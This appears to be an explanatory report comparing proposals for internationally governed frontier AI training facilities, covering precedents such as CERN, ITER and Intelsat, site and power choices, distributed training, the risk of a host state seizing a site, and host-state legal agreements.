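# Proposals for jointly supervised international frontier AI facilities

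## What has been proposed, and the three institutions it is modelled on

A joint frontier AI facility is a proposed international institution through which several states would jointly govern the sites where engineers train the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. An agreement between the states would settle who pays, who gets access and who decides what to build. No group of states has yet trained a leading AI system this way. The idea has circulated since 2017, usually under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have developed it into several quite different plans.

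In this report, a joint facility is one that carries out frontier training at its own sites under its members' joint control. Many proposed institutions are described in similar terms but do not meet that definition. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts proposed institutions into four types. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check that states comply with them. The closest existing bodies are the civil aviation agency ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety research. A Frontier AI Collaborative would "acquire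 or develop" frontier systems and spread access to them.

Of these, the Collaborative comes closest to a joint facility, but it would be one only if it developed systems itself. Ho and colleagues would also accept it contracting with existing companies instead. They model the Safety Project, rather than the Collaborative, on CERN and the fusion project ITER. Their models for the Collaborative are Gavi, a partnership that funds and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in low-income countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank.

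An institute that only publishes scholarship also falls outside the definition. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes one with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, and contrasts it with "CERN for AI" proposals that would put billions into shared infrastructure. The difference in budget comes almost entirely from the cost of training models.

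### What a frontier training run is, and why it needs a place

Current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called model weights. In training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides development into design, training and later enhancement, and identifies training as the stage that takes the most computation. A frontier training run is one that produces a model at or near the limit of current ability.

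Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total follows from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of running time

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests that nobody outside its proposed consortium should be allowed to train a model using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips running at 40 per cent of capacity would pass that limit in about three days if each could perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023. In ninety days they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

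The chips in a run have to exchange results constantly, and distance makes the exchange less efficient, so developers concentrate them in large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a European project would probably have needed about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, in no more than five places, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

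Joint control is conceivable only because of this bulk. Sastry and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect a large cluster, its owner can deny people access to it, and its computing power is easy to measure. Data, algorithms and finished models have none of these properties because they are so easy to copy. Weights are, in the words of the policy researcher Miles Brundage, "just a list of numbers", and whoever copies the list has the model. A group of states can fence and guard a data centre, but keeping the weights, its most valuable product, from being copied out is a separate security problem, and a harder one than any that particle physicists have faced.

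### One phrase, several projects

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017) quotes him telling the audience that strong AI was much further off than many believed. In a *New York Times* essay that summer, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, he argued that university laboratories were too small to solve hard problems such as machine reading, while corporate laboratories had the resources but used them for narrow problems like where to place advertisements. Even OpenAI, with about fifty staff, was tiny next to CERN, where thousands of scientists pursued well-defined goals on budgets of billions and shared their results with the world. Marcus wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a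 public good.

Little of that diagnosis still holds, since companies did put billions into AI and their models read fluently. Later authors kept the idea of states pooling money for equipment that none of them could afford alone, but many of them want a CERN for AI because they worry that it is moving too fast, whereas Marcus thought it was moving too slowly.

The change took some years. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus was still drawing lessons from particle physics for an open scientific debate. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute with a laboratory at an established university rather than a frontier data centre.

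MAGIC, published in October 2023, proposes a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues start from the claim that an AI system may improve rapidly, and become dangerous, during training. If so, inspecting finished models comes too late, and someone has to watch the training as it happens and be able to abort it. They conclude that this requires a monopoly. The argument depends heavily on the first claim. If dangerous abilities usually show up in tests between training stages, ordinary regulators with access to companies' models could catch them, and the case for a monopoly is much weaker. MAGIC explicitly sets aside whether any government would agree to the plan.

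CERN is a precedent in both arguments, for nearly opposite reasons. Marcus admired it for giving its results away. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as an example of controlling a technology by concentrating the equipment on one site, and the facility they propose would be among the most heavily guarded on Earth.

By early 2024 the phrase "CERN for AI" was used so broadly that Sastry and colleagues distinguished four versions. The most general would supply computing power to any large research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models, safely and for widely shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would pursue one particular public good, the ability to understand and control AI systems. Only the frontier version is by definition a joint facility, though the others might share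 its hardware.

The versions need different things from the companies that now lead the field. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, examined the safety version and noted that such a body would probably not control the most capable systems. It would have to study other people's models and rely on commercial laboratories for information they would rather keep. A frontier facility avoids this dependence by training its own models, but it has to match the companies in chips and talent. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* also proposes an international research body, which would study AI risks so that regulators could act on the findings.

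Sastry and colleagues give several arguments for the frontier version. A private company that makes decisions affecting all of humanity has a legitimacy problem, and an international project with accountable governments from every region would have less of one. If each additional frontier developer brings large upfront safety and security risks, one developer may be safer than ten. Rivals could also build trust by raising their investments in step, since a state that has committed enough to the common project is less likely to be hiding another of the same size. But Sastry and colleagues also note that several independent groups might find better safety methods than one. They warn that such a body could be among the most radical expansions of international power in history, that an oppressive government might capture it, and that nobody agrees on how to govern it. They present the project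 as an option worth examining but do not recommend it, which seems about right for the evidence they had.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (August 2025) reduces the overlapping and competing descriptions of a CERN for AI to five organisational concepts, and proposes weighing them with a tool from business strategy. It finds that opinions on the form, function and purpose of a CERN for AI have never been consistent. Governments have added to the confusion by using the analogy for their own programmes. GCSP mentions two: InvestAI, the European Union's public investment scheme for AI, and ICAIN, a computing network that Switzerland launched. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, objects that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the original CERN, which rested on a binding treaty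 between governments.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, raises the more basic objection that a joint project draws attention away from a better option. It urges governments to create an inspection body modelled on the IAEA instead. The essay would still support a joint project if it came with a credible pause in competitive development, but doubts that this is on offer.

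### The proposals side by side

The plans for actual facilities differ most in the dangers they are meant to address. Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, is worried about both the technology and the race to build it. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would merge their efforts into one civilian project. At present, the world's best security engineer and best safety researcher each help only one developer, and perhaps not the one with the most capable system. A merged project would have both, and would be far enough ahead to slow down when safety required it. Brundage wants the project to secure the chips and data centres first, then work on the safety problems, and only then push capabilities well past human level. He expects these stages to overlap, with pilots of new safety measures throughout and some legal and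 commercial bargaining early on. MAGIC would gain the time to slow down by banning competitors, whereas Brundage's project would have to gain it by outperforming them. He concedes that the plan is still far from ready for policymakers.

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) share the concern about highly advanced systems. They compare an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at essentially all economically useful mental work. They would model the running of the international laboratory on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. This model is unusual in the literature, and it fits the danger they have in mind better than an open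 physics laboratory does.

A second group of authors worries mainly about dependence on the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that Europe lags in advanced AI because it invests too little and spreads the money over too many places. The Brussels-based centre first published the report on 4 September 2024 (SwissCore, *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*) and followed it in 2025 with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. The proposed institution's mission is trustworthy AI, but much of the argument for it is about economic strength and strategic autonomy.

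Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, takes an aircraft maker as its model instead of a physics laboratory. European governments backed Airbus because no single European firm could compete with Boeing. The paper proposes a public-private frontier laboratory for "the rest of the world", built on open infrastructure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025, "the Oxford blueprint") addresses much the same countries, which it calls bridge powers, meaning states with real AI capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. Its commercial argument is that banks, hospitals and other high-value users need AI they can control and rely on, and that states with strong courts and data protection are well placed to supply it. This is plausible, though reliability would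 have to make up for any remaining gap in raw ability.

Two further plans put the United States in charge. In 2025 Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher and a main author of the 2024 study of computing power, proposed a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led international project modelled on the satellite organisation of the 1960s. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) instead propose that the two rivals jointly back one laboratory, arguing that a race for AI supremacy would harm both.

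In the table, a dash leaves a point open and does not mean "no".

| Proposal | Proposer | Date | Purpose | Members | Sites | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Ho and colleagues | July 2023 | Wider access to advanced AI | Broad coalition of states, with companies | None required; may contract for access | No |
| MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues | October 2023 | Prevent catastrophe from advanced AI | Open to all states by treaty | One; as a fallback, fewer than ten linked laboratories | Yes |
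| Brundage's "CERN for AI" | Brundage | 2024 | Secure, safe AI in the global interest | Small, growing group of countries and companies | One project, possibly spread over several places | Aims for a large lead |
| European "CERN for AI" | Centre for Future Generations | 2024; blueprint 2025 | Trustworthy AI and European autonomy | EU and EEA states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | One talent hub, one to five computing hubs | No |
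| Allied Public-Private Partnership | Haydn Belfield | 2025 | Frontier training by allies | United States, allies and companies | – | – |
| Airbus for AI | Public AI | September 2025 | Public alternative to US and Chinese AI | Countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and European states | – | No |
| Joint International AI Lab | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | 2025 | Manage risks from highly advanced AI | States that accept close coordination | One laboratory | – |
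| Oxford blueprint | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | November 2025 | Sovereignty and reliable AI | Bridge powers | – | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | William MacAskill | January 2026 | International development of AGI | US-led group of states | – | – |

Whether a proposal would make its facility the only one allowed to train large models is fairly closely tied to its motive. A coalition of bridge powers cannot forbid American or Chinese companies to train such models, and its members want to catch up with those companies anyway. A ban makes sense only if the motive is fear of the technology itself and the leading AI states join. MAGIC therefore needs far more political agreement than the Airbus plan before construction can begin.

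### CERN, ITER and Intelsat

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, builds and runs particle accelerators and detectors, which physicists use to study the constituents of matter. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces it to a suggestion by the French physicist Louis de Broglie at a conference in Lausanne in 1949. The American physicist Isidor Rabi then took up the cause at UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, and twelve European states founded the organisation in 1954. According to Chatham House, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent about a decade designing and building its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. The World Wide Web also began at CERN. Chatham House counted 23 member states, and Estonia and Slovenia have joined since. Science|Business stresses that, besides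 advancing knowledge, the founders wanted a grasp of nuclear technology and independence from the two superpowers, which makes the original CERN rather closer to the Centre for Future Generations' plan than to Marcus's.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, meant to show that a magnetically confined plasma can release about ten times the energy used to heat it. The project grew out of talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Its seven members (the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea) signed the founding agreement in 2006. Hausenloy and colleagues describe ITER as hosting the world's largest experimental fusion reactor, but the reactor has yet to produce any fusion, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of research operations to 2034. For the AI proposals, ITER is mainly evidence that the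 United States, China and Russia can build something expensive together. It probably helped that no member expected fusion to bring anyone an early commercial or military advantage, which at least some of them do expect from frontier AI.

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and operated the first global network of communications satellites. A group of mostly Western states set it up in 1964 under American leadership, when the United States had the rockets and most of the technology but other countries controlled the telephone networks the satellites had to connect to. Its first satellite, Early Bird, launched in 1965 and carried telephone calls and television across the Atlantic. Within a few years the network spanned the globe, and the members replaced their interim arrangements with a permanent treaty that took effect in 1973. Unlike CERN and ITER,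 Intelsat sold a service and earned revenue from the start, so it is the nearest of the three to an organisation that would train models and charge for their use. It is also the only one of the three to have been privatised. The member states turned it into a private company in 2001, as private satellite operators and undersea fibre-optic cables cut into its business, and left a small intergovernmental body to oversee its public-service obligations. The company went through bankruptcy proceedings in the early 2020s, and the Luxembourg operator SES bought it in July 2025.

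## Where the facility would stand

Intelsat's members put their satellites in orbit, outside any country's territory, but a data centre has to stand in a country whose police can enter it and whose grid operator can cut off its power. Plans for a joint AI facility differ on which country that should be because each is meant to address a different concern.

### What each plan asks for

MAGIC has the simplest plan, a single facility in a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location". Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country like Singapore because it has technical expertise, a technocratic government, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Neither power would be likely to accept a monopoly on advanced AI located in the other's territory. With a single site, guards also have only one perimeter to protect, and safety staff have only one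 set of machines to monitor.

The proposal acknowledges that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Its fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would somewhat weaken security and control. It also says that researchers could work remotely instead of moving to the site. This is hard to reconcile with its call for isolated networks and compartmentalised teams, because nobody can log in from home to a computer with no outside connection.

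MacAskill's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with half its computing power in the United States. The other half would be in the remaining founding states, which he lists as the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The main problem for the plan is getting the United States to join at all, and putting half the computing power there makes the project more attractive to Washington. MacAskill also expects electricity to be cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries, and the supply easier to expand than in many of them. He recognises that the United States might take over the data centres once AGI exists, and relies on kill switches and split keys to deter it.

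Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and proposes putting the clusters inside the United States, guarded by American security agencies. He argues that a "virtual" cluster spread over several countries would cost more, run less efficiently, and be harder for outsiders to monitor. Its members would also find it harder to show that they were not conducting a secret training run. Within the United States, he would look for cheap and reliable electricity, available land, and little risk of earthquakes or extreme weather. A nearby international city might help scientific collaboration, as Geneva does for CERN. He also expects domestic politics to influence the choice, as it usually does with large federal spending.

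The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint for a partnership without the United States names no site. It proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. It cites Meta as a warning, since the company had abundant chips and data but appears to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. Members could contribute computing power from data centres in their own countries, although keeping the chips together would have a small advantage. The partnership would use as little computing power as possible that is located in non-member states or under foreign ownership.

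The Centre for Future Generations proposes housing the researchers and the chips in different places. Researchers would work in one hub, in a large city with good transport, plenty of amenities and an existing AI community. The chips would go to between one and five campuses with ample land, fast connections and a steady supply of clean power, such as hydroelectric or nuclear. The centre gives the example of the United States, where the talent lives in California and many of the data centres are in Arizona. Its 2025 blueprint adds a central facility for sensitive work and spreads less sensitive programmes among partner institutions, so that more member states host part of the project.

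| Plan | Where the chips would stand | Where the researchers would work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One site in a neutral state, such as Singapore; as a fallback, fewer than ten laboratories | At the site, or partly remotely | Neutrality and tight control |
| Intelsat for AGI | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | – | American participation |
| Allied Public-Private Partnership | United States | Perhaps near an international city | Security under American leadership |
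| Oxford blueprint | Members' own centres, with some concentration | A few core facilities | Independence and a critical mass of talent |
| European "CERN for AI" | One to five campuses with firm power | One city hub, plus partner institutions | Scale and recruitment |

Separating the laboratory from the data centre is sensible, and it is one of the larger differences from CERN. Experimental physicists had good reason to work near the accelerator, but AI researchers do not need to be near the chips. The leading American companies keep many of their researchers around San Francisco and their chips in states such as Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. A joint project could likewise give one member the laboratory and another the data centre, which would make an agreement easier to reach.

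The plans' aims conflict when it comes to choosing a site. The United States is probably best able to defend a facility against foreign intelligence services, but for the same reason it is also best able to take the facility over. Singapore would threaten the other members less, but it would have to protect one of the world's most valuable targets with a small country's resources. Building a critical mass of researchers requires concentrating them in one place, but governments that pay for a project usually want some of it at home.

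European officials and scientists have already debated whether to use a single site or a distributed institute. According to Science|Business, the scientific adviser Nicole Grobert defended a distributed institute because it would include all parts of Europe, and she thought a single physical location was outdated in an age of home working. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in the same outlet, disagrees, arguing that CERN's physical concentration brought together the talent, money and infrastructure that hard technical problems require. Swissinfo describes the EU's own project as a network of hubs instead of a single headquarters.

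Grobert has a reasonable case for an institute that helps scientists use AI. For frontier training, the European record so far favours concentrating computing power. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the EU's AI Factories programme capped computing investment at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, when companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

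### How CERN and ITER chose their sites

Four places competed to host CERN in 1952: Geneva, Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands and Longjumeau near Paris. The organisation's provisional council chose Geneva that October. The city was central, Switzerland had stayed out of the war, and several international organisations already had offices there. Some local opponents feared that a nuclear laboratory would compromise Swiss neutrality, but Geneva's voters backed it by 16,539 votes to 7,332 in a cantonal referendum in June 1953. CERN's theoretical physicists worked in Copenhagen until 1957.

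A neutral host might find it harder to win a vote for an AI facility than for CERN. CERN was going to publish its results and do no military work, so nobody had much reason to attack it or break in. MAGIC would guard its results, and its neighbours might reasonably worry that someone would try to steal or destroy those results.

ITER's members had no neutral candidate site. By late 2003 they were choosing between Cadarache in southern France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Russia and China supported the French site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one, and a ministerial meeting in Washington that December ended in deadlock. The members chose Cadarache at a meeting in Moscow in June 2005, after the European Union and Japan had agreed on what the losing host would receive.

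Japan gained substantial concessions after losing its bid to host the ITER fusion reactor. It would contribute about a tenth of the construction cost but could fill about a fifth of the staff posts, and the European Union agreed to place some of its share of the contracts with Japanese companies. Europe also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, and the diplomat Kaname Ikeda became the first to hold the post. The European Union also helped pay for a separate fusion research programme in Japan, which included a research centre at Rokkasho and a rebuilt experimental reactor at Naka.

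The founders of an AI facility could strike a bargain like ITER's, giving the state that lost the bid to host the main data centre the research hub, the directorship or a second data centre for running finished models. But ITER's bargain concerned jobs, contracts and prestige. The host of an AI facility might seize it, and a fifth of the staff posts would probably not compensate other states for that risk.

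An eighteen-month dispute over the site, like ITER's between the Washington and Moscow meetings, would also do more harm in AI than it did in fusion. The record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the sites through satellite images and permits. At that rate, the record would grow almost sixfold in eighteen months, and a facility planned at the start of the dispute would be far too small by the time the members agreed on a site.

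### Neutral ground and electricity

A current frontier site uses as much electricity as a large city. The city of San Diego, for example, draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at about 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. These figures cover the computing equipment that the sites can already power, and several owners plan much larger sites.

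Singapore has more than 1,400 MW of data-centre capacity, built up over decades and now used by banks, cloud companies and everyone else. New Carlisle alone equals about three quarters of that. Land and power are so scarce in Singapore that the government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It cautiously resumed approvals in 2022, and the following year it divided about 80 MW among four applicants. Its 2024 plan promised at least 300 MW more, which is less than a third of New Carlisle's capacity.

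Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts (GW), which he likens to the demand of a city of a million people. That comparison seems too modest, since 5 GW would supply San Diego, with its roughly 1.4 million residents, about six times over. All of Singapore uses about 6.5 GW on average. To host such a site, the country would have to rebuild its electricity system or import so much power that it would depend on its neighbours, which would weaken the case for its neutrality.

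Hausenloy and colleagues have a possible answer, although they do not make it themselves. A facility with a monopoly does not have to keep up with anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin with models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, and to expand slowly after it has made them safe. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. The centre's own plan allows 470 MW for 200,000 superchips, or about 2.35 kilowatts each. Even if all 5,000 were superchips, they would need less than 12 MW:

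5,000 superchips × 2.35 kW ≈ 11.8 MW

Singapore could easily find that, but it is a good choice only if MAGIC has already succeeded politically and the worldwide ban holds. A small neutral state can then host the world's only advanced AI laboratory, which can work without hurry. If another country breaks the ban, or if the founders insist on starting from the largest models of 2026, the facility needs a larger host.

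The competitive plans cannot avoid the problem this way. The European plan's 470 MW was for all its campuses combined, and New Carlisle alone can now draw more than twice that.

Belfield names Canada, France and Scandinavia as allies with cheap industrial energy and plenty of generating capacity. France exported about 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, an average surplus of about 10 GW. On paper, that would run several sites the size of New Carlisle, but a national surplus does not guarantee a strong enough grid connection at any one place. To shorten the wait for connections and permits, the Centre for Future Generations has proposed special EU zones with pre-approved sites, room for on-site power stations and a single permitting office.

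This is a problem for Intelsat for AGI, because Canada is the only one of Belfield's energy-rich allies on MacAskill's list of founding members. Several of the other founders are on it because they make chips or chip-making equipment, and Japan, South Korea and Germany depend heavily on imported fuel. MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. If power needs grew in proportion from New Carlisle's, the half outside the United States would need about 1.6 GW for a run three times larger and more than 5 GW for one ten times larger. Canada and Australia could probably supply much of this in time, but the plan would be stronger with France or Norway among the founders.

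The need for chips further narrows the choice of neutral hosts. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A competitive site would therefore need American-designed chips, and Washington controls their export. The United Arab Emirates has the money and energy for a very large site, and in 2025 it announced a 5 GW campus with the United States, but it too needs American permission for the chips. A country in this position might be diplomatically neutral, but it would still depend on the United States for its hardware.

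### Splitting a training run between distant sites

If no country acceptable to the members has enough electricity, they could train one model at several sites. Whether this works depends on how much data the sites must exchange, and how often.

In the most common method of training a model across several sites, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. Each site calculates changes to the model's weights, and the sites then average these changes so that all the copies stay identical. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 16 trillion bits, which would take 16 seconds to send over a dedicated link carrying a trillion bits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips are idle for longer than they are computing, unless engineers can compress the changes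 or send them while the chips are computing.

Distance matters much less than the capacity of the line. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal crosses 10,000 kilometres in a twentieth of a second.

The sites can reduce this delay by exchanging changes less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo in 2023, in which each site takes hundreds of steps on its own before the sites average their copies of the model. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 16-second transfer in the example happens once every 5,000 seconds and adds about 0.3 per cent to the training time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn a little less from the same amount of computation. This loss tends to grow with the number of sites.

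Practice has moved quickly. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model of 1.3 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separated machines. By 2025, Google and OpenAI had both reported training leading models across several data centres, and Microsoft had linked large sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, to work on the same jobs. These companies own or lease very fast connections. Projects that rely on the ordinary internet have managed much less. The largest public example from early 2026, Covenant-72B, had 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token:

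6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about forty times more, and GPT-4 was by then three years old.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate sites than some other kinds of training. A model attempts many tasks, and engineers adjust its weights according to how well it did. Separate sites can generate the attempts and send back only the results, and they need to receive little besides occasional updated weights. Prime Intellect, a company that specialises in distributed training, used this approach in 2025 for a model with 32 billion weights. As developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, separate sites become more useful.

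A few large sites on dedicated cables look practical today, but dozens of small ones do not, so the Centre for Future Generations was right to reject a data centre in every member state and allow up to five. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is somewhat more optimistic about distributed computing. It suggests that members could combine their centres for the main stage of training and use them separately for specialised adjustments and for running finished models. It points to work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol, in which each centre contributes to shared training without handing over its data. This work is evidence that such cooperation is possible, but not that it can produce a frontier model.

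Distributed training carries a security risk that the efficiency figures don't measure. If every site holds a complete copy of the model, a thief could steal it from any of them, and any host that seizes its site gets the whole model. Engineers could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that no host holds a working model. But the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and any host could stop the entire run by switching off its part. The members would have to weigh the risk of theft or seizure against the risk of a shutdown.

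### If a host seized its share

In 1946, American officials faced a similar question about where to put nuclear plants. A board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drafted a plan for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory. A seizure would warn the other countries, which would still have plants on their own territory.

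The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations that year, so nobody has tested the idea. It carries over fairly well to computing. Suppose that a joint facility could complete a certain training run in 90 days using all its chips, that speed is proportional to the number of chips, and that nobody brings in chips from elsewhere. If a host seizes everything on its soil, the two sides are left with the following:

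| Host's share | Left to the other members | Ratio, host to others | Host's time for the run | Others' time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | No contest | 90 days | Never |
| 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 180 days | 180 days |
| 20% | 80% | 1 to 4 | 450 days | 113 days |

If the host holds 100 per cent, the other members cannot enforce their rights once it stops honouring them. If it holds 20 per cent, it would be foolish to stop honouring them, provided that the others continue to work together. At 50 per cent, the result depends heavily on whether they do. In MacAskill's plan, eight countries own the non-American half. If they divided it equally and then stopped cooperating, each would have 6.25 per cent of the original total, an eighth of the American share, and would need almost four years for the same run.

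Even a small share of the project's computing power could be dangerous if a host seized it. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in 2024 that a single campus with 40,000 superchips, a fifth of the total in its plan, could train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. If a host seized its site after the project had built AGI, and the site held a full copy of the weights, it could use the model immediately without training anything.

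The example also leaves out the chips that a host already has at home, which changes the result most for the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives American AI computing in October 2025 as equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that of the other G7 countries combined as 79,000. Both totals have grown since, but they will do for an illustration. Add a joint facility with a million H100-equivalents of its own, and let the other G7 countries stand in for the remaining members. If the United States seized half the facility and commandeered every private data centre on its soil, it would have 1,579,000 against 579,000, a lead of almost three to one. If it had hosted only 20 per cent, it would still lead by about three to two:

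(200,000 + 1,079,000) ÷ (800,000 + 79,000) ≈ 1.5

Washington would struggle to use all those companies' chips for one purpose, so this somewhat overstates its advantage. Even so, spreading the sites protects much better against a host like Canada or Singapore than against the United States, the country whose defection worries MacAskill most.

The remaining members would also have some leverage after a seizure, because the data centre would quickly fall behind without new chips. If the largest sites keep doubling every seven months and the host cannot buy new chips, a cluster that matched the world's largest when it was seized would be a quarter of the size of the largest fourteen months later. MacAskill's founding members include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make equipment and components that chip factories cannot easily replace, so an embargo by the group would be a serious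 threat to most hosts. An embargo against the United States would hurt both sides, because Nvidia, which designs the chips, is American.

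## What the host state would have to agree to

A state that hosts a joint facility gives up some control over the site. The other members need the host to agree to this in writing before they send money and chips, because its police could otherwise search the site and its tax office could tax the facility like any local company. The host has demands too, above all the power to act if something on the site endangers its people. CERN and ITER agreed on these terms with their hosts in quite different ways.

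### From a treaty to a working site

Member states first sign a founding treaty that creates an organisation and gives it legal personality, so that it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Article 5 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) gives ITER this standing in every member's territory and lets it make agreements with states. The organisation can then negotiate a host agreement, the treaty that sets the legal status of its site and staff.

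CERN's founders signed its convention on 1 July 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954, according to the preamble of a later CERN protocol on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (2007). Article IX gave CERN legal personality in its member states and left its immunities to further agreements, according to Lawreader's copy of the convention, *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*. Switzerland and CERN signed their agreement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), on 11 June 1955.

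Under Article 3 of the Swiss agreement, CERN's land and buildings are inviolable, so no Swiss official may enter without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised deputy. Article 4 extends inviolability to the archives and every document CERN owns or holds. Under Article 6, nobody can sue CERN unless its council, or someone the council has chosen, waives the immunity. The same article protects CERN's property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it.

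Most staff have a narrower immunity. Swiss courts cannot try them for what they do, say or write in the course of their duties, but can try them for unrelated crimes such as bank robbery. Under Article 22, the immunity exists to keep the organisation free to work and its staff independent, and the director-general must lift an employee's immunity if it obstructs justice and CERN can do without it. CERN pays no tax on the property it owns and uses, but it pays ordinary charges for public services. Its foreign staff pay no Swiss tax on their CERN salaries, and customs relief follows the Swiss rules for international organisations.

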